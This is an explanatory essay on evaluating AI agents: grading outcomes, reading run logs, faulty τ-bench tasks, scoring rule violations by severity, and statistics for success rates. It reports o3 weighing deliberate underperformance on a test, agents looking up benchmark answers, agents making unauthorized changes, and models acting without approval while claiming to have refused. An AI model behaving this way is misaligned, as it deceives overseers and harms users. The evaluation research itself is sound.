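Anthropic found that tests requiring an agent to make particular tool calls in a particular order are brittle, because agents regularly find valid methods the test's designers hadn't thought of. It advises that "it's often better to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex coding tasks.

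Grading the result is also quick, since a program can compare two databases in a moment, while the log of a long run may contain millions of tokens. It also avoids rewarding agents for looking busy. If a grader gave marks for signs of diligence, such as writing a plan or rereading the policy, developers would select agents that do these things whether or not they help.

Google wants the grader to also consider whether the agent's steps were safe, and Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until somebody has read some of the logs. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher found ambiguous tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. After those problems were fixed, the same model scored 95 percent with a less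 restrictive scaffold.

### Capability, usefulness and safety

Kirgis and colleagues argue that people use benchmark scores to draw three conclusions that results alone can't support: that an agent has a certain ability, that the ability will be useful in practice, and that the agent is safe to deploy.

A pass doesn't always show that an agent has the ability being tested, because the agent may have passed without using it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares agents on nine benchmarks, including a test of whether they can answer questions by searching the web. The logs showed eight cases in which an agent had found the benchmark's answers online.

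An accurate score can also be a poor guide to usefulness. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of cybersecurity agents whose performance kept improving as they used more tokens, up to 50 million. A benchmark that stops agents much earlier measures what they can do within its token limit but understates what they could do for someone willing to pay for more. Evaluators can learn from the logs how many runs failed because they hit the limit.

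Their safety example is OpenAI's o3, which considered deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities before it answered honestly. A model that had never considered this would have given the same answer, so checking the answer could not tell the two apart.

Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle that people should write better benchmarks, but they argue that even careful evaluators can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer. Someone has to notice the shortcuts they miss before anyone can close them.

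### Four principles of log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for reading logs. An evaluator should begin by choosing which conclusion to test, because that determines how much evidence is needed. If the invented shop wants to know whether its agent ever pays strangers, a few confirmed cases are enough. Staff can check each suspicious log, so the search should miss as few cases as possible, even if it raises false alarms. If the shop wants to know how much skipping the policy lookup lowers the success rate, false alarms matter as much as misses, because both distort the estimate.

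The evaluator should then confirm that the logs contain the information needed to answer the question. If a log omits the agent's instructions, for example, nobody can tell from it whether the agent broke them. This problem is common because the instructions may come partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model's developer.

The third principle is about the labels that a reader, usually a language model, assigns to each log. The evaluator starts with a broad question, reads some logs and narrows the question to a rubric with specific conditions. People then label a separate set of logs so the evaluator can measure how often the model agrees with their labels.

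Finally, the evaluator should compare the labels with the results. If every agent that tried to cheat failed anyway, cheating didn't inflate the score. Suppose 90 percent of the shop's runs with a policy lookup succeed, compared with 60 percent without one. The risk ratio is 1.5, but this doesn't prove that lookups help, because the agent may skip them in harder cases. The shop could test whether they help by requiring a lookup in a random half of cases.

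### Half of an airline benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues applied these principles to the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that compares the final database with a prepared one. They used runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They measured consistency by pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all five runs.

The researchers suspected that flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures, so they looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5 percent of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. Both patterns suggest a faulty answer key, and the researchers used them to develop a rubric.

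The researchers then used two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to apply the rubric to failed runs. Each model received the log, the airline's policy and the answer key. It first assessed whether the agent had followed the policy and done what the customer could reasonably have meant. If the agent had, the model classified the cause of the failure as either an ambiguous request or an answer key that conflicted with the policy or the database. The researchers checked every task by hand afterward.

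They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy prohibited. Eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, including a tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin that changed only the price.

Removing the faulty tasks raised the models' average pass^5 from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, so the original figure had understated their consistency by nearly half. The two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6 percent on the faulty tasks. Faulty tasks lower this measure especially because an agent gets credit for a task only if all five runs pass, and correct runs can fail every time if the answer key is wrong.

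The corrected figure may be too high. The models read only failed runs, so they could find false failures but not false passes. The researchers also started from tasks that agents usually fail, so removing one that was difficult but not faulty would raise the average. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about which tasks are faulty. Researchers at Amazon had separately identified 24, and the two teams disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks.

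GPT-5 identified 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 24 but also flagged 9 sound ones. Without the hand check, an evaluator who trusted either model would have thrown out about two-thirds of the benchmark.

The researchers also used the logs to predict how agents would cope with pushy customers. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. Giving in usually changes the database, so many of these runs would have failed anyway. The log adds the reason for the failure, and an airline would much rather have an agent that fails by being unhelpful than one that gives away free flights. (Both models are old, and 13 tasks are too few for a precise comparison.)

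### The same result with different consequences

Four invented refund runs show how much a pass rate can hide.

| What the agent does | Result | Rule broken | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the customer's identity and pays $40 | Pass | None | None |
| Pays the right customer $40 without checking | Pass | Identity check | Medium |
| Pays nothing and hands the case to a clerk | Fail | None | None |
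| Pays a stranger $400 | Fail | Identity check and amount | High |

The pass rate is 50 percent, which hides that the second run was worse than the first and the fourth worse than the third. Real benchmarks hide such differences too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* points out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

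An agent can also do what the user asked but make other changes the user didn't authorize. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the user authorized, and software compares the agent's changes with that list. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer about an outage shouldn't also comment on a linked internal ticket.

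Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8 percent included an unauthorized change. That figure is somewhat inflated because in ambiguous tasks, where the agent should ask a question first, the goal counts as met whatever the agent does. On the unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1 percent. The models differed much more in unauthorized changes than in success. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1 percent, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9 percent and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent. The test measures whether the user gave permission, not whether the change did harm, and some users might have welcomed the extra comment.

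Comparing the whole final database with a correct one would catch many of these changes. This may explain why *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found few hidden violations on the airline tasks of τ-bench's successor. A forbidden change often makes the run fail, so only 1 of 152 successes broke a rule in one set of runs, and 10 of 189 in another. But the paper also cites runs by another model in which 17 of 98 successes broke a rule.

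A final database is less useful for checking rules about the order of events. In *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), agents help simulated patients obtain care in 47 scenarios based on real cases. An agent needs the patient's consent before it sends their records to a clinic. If it sends them first and gets consent afterwards, the final database may look fine, so the software checks permission at each action. Across 14 models, 921 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of them (28 percent) broke a rule. The agent lacked a necessary permission in 164 of these 254 runs, acted or made a statement without the required evidence in 126, and did something expressly prohibited in 88.

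Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 each reached every outcome without breaking a rule in 52.5 percent of their runs. If an operator looked only at outcomes, Claude Opus 5 would seem clearly better, because it reached all of them in 81.6 percent of its runs and Grok 4.6 did so in 66.0 percent.

The share of successful runs in which the agent broke a rule depends heavily on which rules are counted. On τ-bench, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) puts it at about 27 percent for GPT-5 and up to 78 percent for a Mistral model. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the successor benchmark. However, the violations it counts include sending the customer a message while calling a tool and adding $248 and $259 without using the calculator tool. A shop has little reason to care about either if the sum is right. Such percentages are hard to interpret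 without the list of rules and some measure of how serious each violation was.

### Recording severity separately

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate how often an agent breaks rules from how bad the violations are. Each run that breaks a rule gets a weight for its worst violation: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If p is the share of runs with a violation and s is the average weight among those runs, then

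safety score = 1 − p × s.

Suppose one refund agent breaks a rule in 54 of 1,000 runs, always with low severity, so p × s = 0.054 × 0.25 = 0.0135. A second agent breaks a rule in 40 runs, of which 30 are low severity, eight medium and two high. Its severity weights add up to 13.5 over 1,000 runs, so p × s is again 0.0135, and both agents score 0.9865. But if the two high-severity cases exposed customers' card details, the shop should prefer the first agent.

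Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters. As the example shows, the safety score can hide them too. The shop should therefore record the number of violations at each severity level alongside the success rate, not blended into it. The weights are also a matter of judgment, since few shops would accept one leak of card details to avoid four missing confirmation emails.

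Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to identify violations and rate their severity, which introduces the usual errors of model judges. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) instead calculates damage from changes to the database. Software compares every record before and after the run. It assigns each harmful change a severity class and, where the records include prices, a dollar amount. Some damage is irreversible because the agent's tools can't undo it, such as a deleted record or a sent message. In other cases, somebody can reset the record, but the agent has already acted without the approval it needed.

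In one of Khurdi's tasks, the agent had to stop until a review board approved a change. Models from one family made the change while saying they had refused. Khurdi warns that a grader who relied on the transcript would count those runs as safe refusals. A single clean run is also weak evidence of safety. For 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes caused damage, one run would have missed the problem 80 percent of the time on average.

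### Logs as evidence and counts as scores

People who keep detailed logs can easily go back to scoring activity. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* sensibly advises developers to record every plan, tool call and side effect. But it also suggests including limits in the definition of success, such as updating a record "within two tool calls", and holding agents to budgets for tokens and calls.

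Budgets help to control costs, which can differ widely between agents with similar results. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, one agent cost $171 to test on a web benchmark and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. But if success also requires staying within a limit of, say, two calls, an agent that updates the right record and uses a third call to confirm the update would fail. In the same study, agents that explicitly checked their work were between 13 and 87 percent more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to be wary of a score that penalizes checking.

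A log entry is evidence about the outcome when it helps establish what happened. For example, an entry can show that the refund agent followed the rule by looking up the customer's identity before it ordered the payment, but the fact that it made 14 calls doesn't show this. The shop can record the cost of each run in a separate column and decide how much it is willing to pay for a correct refund.

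### Errors, cost and unusual methods

One objection to log analysis is that whoever reads the logs will make mistakes, so evaluators must also check the reader's accuracy. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a particular behaviour in a finished log is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and that an imperfect signal is still useful.

There is evidence that scanners, which are automated log readers, can accurately detect obvious behaviour. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built to detect when an agent refuses a task. A keyword search had missed many refusals, but a language model with a clear rubric achieved an F1 score of 0.998 on a validation set of 400. F1 combines false alarms and misses into one score, with a maximum of 1.

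Scanners do much worse when they need to understand what a test is for. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners for four kinds of benchmark flaw and compared them with human graders. F1 ranged from 0.74 for detecting guessable answers to 0.14 for broken tools. One of the broken-tool scanners caught 74 percent of real cases, but its F1 of 0.27 implies that only about one in six of its flags was correct. Some scanners treated missing software packages as a fault in CORE-Bench, where installing them is part of the task. An operator can use such a scanner to choose which logs a person reads, but shouldn't report its flags as a count of violations. The human graders may also have missed some flaws, particularly in long logs.

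A second objection is that reading logs costs too much. Mohl and colleagues note that some evaluations use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens per task, far more than anyone could read. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a model has to read each log only a few times, and that an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely than from paying for extra runs. People still have to check what the model finds, but they can check a sample. Mohl and colleagues calculate that if human readers catch 80 percent of violations and find none in about 75 random logs, they can rule out a violation rate of 5 percent or more with reasonable confidence. At five minutes a log, reading 75 logs would take the shop a little over six hours.

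Sampling helps much less with rare disasters. If one run in 1,000 exposed a customer's card details, a sample of 75 would have about a 7 percent chance of including it. The shop needs automatic checks on every run for the harms it most fears, such as a refund larger than the order price.

A benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where a shortcut that worked on the benchmark may not exist. Kirgis and colleagues make this point in reply to the remaining objection, that judging an agent's path punishes good but unusual methods. According to this objection, success by an unexpected route might simply show how capable the agent is. They reply that it confuses a benchmark with real work.

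That reply is convincing for benchmarks, but less so for a live shop. If the right customer has the right amount and the agent broke no rule that matters, the shop has no reason to object to an odd series of steps. Anthropic's warning against fixed sequences of tool calls therefore still applies. But an evaluator can prohibit particular actions without prescribing every step. Vasudevan and colleagues let agents contact people in any order the permissions allow, and they accept alternative end states for some outcomes.

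Reading logs can also reveal when a grader has rejected a good result reached by an unusual method, such as Claude Opus 4.5's use of the airline loophole.

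## How uncertain a measured success rate is

The invented shop's database check passed 860 of the month's 1,000 refund requests, or 86 percent. Luck and the check's mistakes both affect that figure. Before the shop can work out by how much, it has to decide what the 86 percent is meant to estimate.

### Which success rate?

The check covered every request last month, so the share of that month's requests that passed is exactly 86 percent. If the shop wants to know what share of all such requests would pass, last month's are only a sample, and a different 1,000 would have given a slightly different figure. Statisticians call the exact quantity that someone is trying to measure the estimand.

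*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of test items and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because only estimates of generalized accuracy include the uncertainty from which items ended up in the benchmark. A developer who reruns the same tests after every update may need only benchmark accuracy, but an operator choosing an agent nearly always needs generalized accuracy, because its customers won't send in the benchmark's tasks.

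Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the chance p that a system succeeds at an item depends on the system's ability a and the item's difficulty d:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d.

The difficulties are assumed to follow a bell curve. Fitting this model to many systems' results gives an estimate of each system's ability and each item's difficulty. Evaluators can then use odd difficulties to find faulty items. The fit also separates differences between items from inconsistency on the same item. For example, a group of language models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about tables and on questions about formal fallacies, but their results on the table problems varied more between questions and were more consistent on any one question.

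In NIST's test on 22 models and three question-and-answer benchmarks, the method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did. The added precision depends on further assumptions, which evaluators can only partly check.

No formula can correct for test tasks that differ from the operator's own work. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then scored the results on a million flights from 2006 that the agents never saw. Using so many flights made the scores very precise, but on flights from 2007, the improved programs kept only a third of their gain over the original.

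### Ten runs of one task are not ten tasks

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. If an agent makes n independent runs and each succeeds with probability p, the standard error of its success rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For the shop's 860 passes in 1,000 requests, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 84 to 88 percent. If the shop repeated the measurement many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true rate.

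Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 50 tasks, runs each one ten times and sees 350 successes in 500 runs. With n = 500, the formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points. But runs of the same task aren't independent, because some tasks are easy and others are hard. If the agent succeeds at a task once, it will probably succeed at it again.

The within-task correlation ρ measures this dependence. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. Take m runs of one task. Their total number of successes has a variance made up of m single-run variances, each p(1 − p), and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρp(1 − p). Adding them gives

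m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the m runs of a task were independent, the variance of their number of successes would be m × p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. A correlation of ρ between runs multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The standard error is then larger by a factor of √5.5, rising from 2.0 to 4.8 percentage points, and the 500 runs give about as much information as 91 independent runs.

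The table compares this test with some alternatives, again assuming a success rate of 70 percent and a correlation of 0.5.

| Test | Standard error for these tasks only | Standard error for all similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run each | 4.6 points | 6.5 points |
| 50 tasks, ten runs each | 1.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 50 tasks, unlimited runs | 0 | 4.6 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

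For the 50 tasks with ten runs each, the simple formula's 2.0 points is too large an uncertainty for the success rate on those tasks and much too small for the rate across the wider population of tasks. Further runs can't reduce the uncertainty for the wider population below 4.6 points, because they add no new tasks.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which ran most agents 64 times on each question, reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether agents can combine facts from several documents. The paper also shows that an evaluator should spread a fixed number of runs over as many tasks as possible. If tasks account for five times as much variance as inconsistency does, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard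 error 68 percent lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

However, the same paper recommends a formula for confidence intervals that treats every run as independent. GPT-5 with web search scored 44.2 percent on GAIA's 26 hardest questions, with a correlation of 0.63 between runs of the same question. For 1,664 runs, the paper's formula gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, but allowing for the correlation raises it to 7.8 points.

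Whether an improvement in accuracy is real depends on its size compared with its standard error. Mustahsan and colleagues advise operators to trust an improvement only if the correlation rises too, but this is too strict, because an agent can improve without a higher correlation. A higher correlation is still useful to know about, since it means the agent's results depend more on the task and less on luck.

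### How far identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs to measure how much an unchanged agent's score varies. They tested 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. A combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points.

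The scores of two identical agents, each run once on the benchmark, will therefore typically differ by about two points. A two-point improvement measured from single runs may be due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a real two-point gain would take about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point gain about 36. These run counts apply to performance on the same 500 tasks. Showing that the gain extends to other software would take more tasks.

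Their data also provide a rough check on the correlation in the example above. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4 percent with one of the scaffolds. If all the tasks had been equally hard, its scores would have had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, but the actual standard deviation was 1.5. That implies a within-task correlation of about 0.5.

Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token, because small rounding differences arise from the hardware and from the other requests the server is processing. In one pair of runs, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked in a single file and eventually put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

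In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly across them from 0 to 100 percent. At temperature zero, it gets every question right where that chance was above 50 percent and every question wrong where it was below. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions. Lowering the temperature also means that the evaluator measures a different system from the one customers will use.

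Scores on smaller test sets vary more between repeated runs. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) evaluated one trained model twice on several benchmarks. Most scores changed by between 0.3 and 3.7 points, but the score on a set of 50 finance tasks changed by about 11 points. *ReFold* (2026) ran seven configurations of a coding agent twice on 50 tasks. The number of successes changed by one to three in six configurations and rose from 17 to 25 in the seventh. The paper nevertheless concludes that differences of up to four tasks are within the noise.

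A stable total can also hide unstable results on individual tasks. One of *ReFold*'s configurations solved 27 tasks in its first run and 24 in its second, but the second run failed seven tasks that the first had solved and solved four that the first had failed. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but it passed only 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, the same model's scores on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 in three runs, although the software started in the same state each time.

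Some measurements have found less variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, repeated its evaluation three times for two models. The standard deviations were 1.2 and 0.7 points, and the models' ranking didn't change. But three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, gives the relative error of a standard deviation based on R runs as 1/√(2(R − 1)), which is about 27 percent for Roig's usual eight runs and 50 percent for three.

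Part of the variation comes from the grader. When *MM-ToolSandBox* had its model judge grade the same logs three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make software faster, found standard deviations of 2.5 to 4.4 points between independent runs. It attributes about a third of that variance to measuring and judging the same submissions again, though it had too few runs to estimate that share precisely. Ten submissions switched between correct and incorrect when they were judged again.

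In the flight-delay study, the most detailed look at a single task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. A typical pairing's results on their accuracy measure had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst pairings' averages. A team comparing two agents on the same model with three runs of each would have ranked the weaker agent higher 28 to 44 percent of the time. Telling apart the most different agents on each of two models would have taken between 39 and 113 runs per agent.

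They also found that a larger model beat a smaller one by 0.0091 on average. With about 150 runs of each, this difference was more than seven standard errors from zero, so it was almost certainly real. Even so, if a team ran each model once, the smaller one would win 28 percent of the time, because single runs vary much more than an average of 150 runs does.

### Tasks that share a source

Results on different tasks can be correlated, just as results from repeated runs are. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between results in the same group. Clustering tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, but raised it by only about 10 percent on another.

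*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much more a score varies when the same number of problems comes from fewer sources. A small mathematics model answered 100 school problems. Its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The simple formula gave intervals of about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates its 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

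The effect was smaller for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, where differences between software projects account for only about 3 percent of the variance in a typical agent's results. But even a small correlation between tasks from the same project matters when a sample includes many of them. With 20 tasks from each of two projects, the standard deviation of the measured success rate was 9.0 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks chosen at random. The 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise an estimate as 26 random ones.

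Clustered methods are unreliable with few groups. Qiu estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole projects from the evaluated set. With two projects, the 95 percent intervals contained the true score 53 percent of the time. With one project they never did, because there was no other project to compare it with. Earlier results from other agents can supply the missing information. Using ten agents' public scores, Qiu predicted the typical increase in standard deviation for 119 others to within 3 percent, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. Individual agents varied a good deal around that typical increase.

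Refund requests also come in groups. If a faulty batch of lamps produces 200 similar requests, an agent that misreads the lamp's warranty may get all 200 wrong. Suppose the shop's 1,000 requests involve 50 products, with 20 requests each, and outcomes for the same product have a correlation of only 0.05. The design effect is then 1.95, which raises the standard error of the pass rate from 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points.

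### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose the shop replays the 1,000 requests in a simulator to compare its current agent with a new one. The current agent passes 860 and the new one passes 880. If the shop treats these as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 percentage points, and chance could easily explain the new agent's two-point lead.

Miller recommends a paired comparison, which looks at how the two agents did on each request. Suppose both agents pass 840 requests and both fail 100. Only the current agent passes another 20, and only the new agent passes the remaining 40. Score each request +1 if only the new agent passes, −1 if only the current one does and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.02, and the variance is 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596. The standard error of the difference is therefore

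√(0.0596/1,000) = 0.0077,

or 0.77 points. The lead is still two points, but its 95 percent interval now runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points. Pairing helps because it removes the variation that comes from some requests being harder than others for both agents.

The shop can use the same variance to plan a test. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference δ, while limiting false alarms to 5 percent, it needs about

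n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

requests, where V is the variance of the paired scores. With V = 0.0596 and a difference of two points, that is about 1,170 requests. A one-point difference would need about 4,700, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. That calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but the example's stated assumptions imply 1/12, which gives about 727 questions. With either figure, a benchmark of 50 tasks has little chance of showing which of two agents is better when they are a few points apart.

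Repeating each task also reduces V, but only the part that comes from inconsistency. *ReFold* shows how large that part can be. Its paired runs used identical configurations, so every change between success and failure was due to chance. An evaluator who ran two different agents once each could have mistaken such changes for differences in ability.

### Perfect scores and small samples

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Miller recommends this interval for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that evaluators shouldn't use it with fewer than a few hundred.

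The problem is most obvious when an agent succeeds in all 20 of 20 runs. Its measured success rate is 1, so the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/20) = 0. The interval then contains only 100 percent, which would mean that the agent never fails, but 20 successes can't establish that.

A better method is to find the true success rates that are compatible with the result. If the true rate is p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is p²⁰, which is 2.5 percent when p is 0.832. The two-sided 95 percent interval therefore has a lower bound of 83.2 percent, so a perfect record over 20 runs is compatible with an agent that fails one run in six.

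This is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least the stated coverage but is often wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer either the Wilson interval, a different approximation that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely and then updates on the results. Both intervals have a lower bound of about 83.9 percent here. Standard software can compute all three almost instantly.

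Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on 80,000 simulated sets of results, each covering 3 to 100 tasks. Even with 100 tasks, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well at every size. When the tasks came in groups, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the grouping had the right coverage throughout.

The simulations somewhat favored the Bayesian methods, because they generated the true success rates from the same distribution that the methods assumed. In further tests where the two distributions differed, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones and often did better. The choice of interval makes little difference in large samples. For the shop's 860 passes in 1,000, the usual interval runs from 83.8 to 88.2 percent and Wilson's from 83.7 to 88.0 percent.

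### Harms that nobody has seen

Suppose none of the 1,000 refund runs exposed a customer's card details. If the true leak rate were q, the chance of seeing no leaks would be (1 − q)^1,000, which is 5 percent when q is about 3/1,000. The shop can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. In general, if a harm never occurs in n independent runs, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

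Even with a bound of 0.3 percent, the shop could expect as many as 36 leaks a year from its 12,000 annual requests. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a leak.

(The rule gives a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5 percent risk of error on one side. For 20 successes in 20 runs, the exact one-sided bound on the failure rate is 13.9 percent, close to the rule's 3/20. The two-sided interval above is more cautious and allows a failure rate of up to 16.8 percent.)

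The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. If the shop's monitoring catches only 80 percent of leaks, 1,000 clean runs count as 800, and the bound rises to about 0.38 percent. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If an evaluator runs 50 tasks 20 times each and whether a leak occurs depends entirely on the task, the 1,000 runs count as only 50, and the bound is about 6 percent.

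### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The shop's interval of 84 to 88 percent describes how often requests pass the database check. The shop would rather know how often the agent handles a request correctly, which requires people to audit the check.

Suppose auditors examine a random 100 of the 860 passes and find that the agent was right in 90. They also examine a random 50 of the 140 failures and find that the agent was right in five, for example because it had properly refused a refund. If these shares hold for the rest of the month, the agent's true success rate was

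0.86 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.10 = 0.788,

or 78.8 percent. This is below the entire interval of 84 to 88 percent, which allowed for luck but not for the check's mistakes.

The corrected estimate has its own uncertainty, which comes from three sources. Each variance below is in squared percentage points.

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of 100 passes | 0.86² × 0.90 × 0.10/100 | 6.7 | 86% |
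| Audit of 50 failures | 0.14² × 0.10 × 0.90/50 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Chance in which requests arrived | (0.90 − 0.10)² × 0.86 × 0.14/1,000 | 0.8 | 10% |

For last month's requests alone, the audit is the only source of uncertainty, because the check covered all of them. The standard error is 2.6 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 74 to 84 percent. (Correcting for the sizable share of cases the auditors saw would narrow it slightly.) For all requests of this kind, the third source adds uncertainty too, widening the interval to about 73 to 84 percent.

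The audit therefore contributes about 90 percent of the variance even for the wider question. Running the automatic check on 10,000 requests instead of 1,000 would lower the standard error from 2.8 to only 2.7 points, while auditing 400 passes instead of 100 would lower it to 1.7.

This method translates each verdict of the check into a probability that the agent was right, then averages the probabilities. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that this approach makes the best use of the data when the audited cases are a random sample of the whole. They compare it with the older Rogan–Gladen correction, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends that correction for model judges. It is

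θ = (r + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where θ is the true success rate, r is the measured pass rate, q₁ is the share of good results that the grader passes and q₀ is the share of bad results that it fails. In the refund example, the audit implies that q₁ is 98.2 percent and q₀ is 59.4 percent. The formula then gives 78.8 percent again.

The two methods can disagree when the shop reuses an old audit. Suppose nobody audits next month's 1,000 requests, and the check passes 900 of them. If 90 percent of the requests that pass and 10 percent of those that fail are still handled correctly, the success rate is 82 percent. If instead the check still passes 98.2 percent of good results and fails 59.4 percent of bad ones, the success rate is about 86 percent. The second assumption is more plausible if the agent simply handled more requests correctly. Neither is safe if the agent has started making a new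 kind of mistake that the check can't detect, such as refunding too much. A new audit would show whether either assumption holds.

The Rogan–Gladen correction also becomes unreliable when the grader is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction's denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, measures how well the grader tells good results from bad, and that the interval can become very wide when the denominator is small. At a value of 0.1, an error of one point in the measured pass rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one. *Catching One in Five* describes an extreme case in which a model judge reported no defects where human reviewers confirmed 23, so no correction based on the judge's own count could have recovered them.

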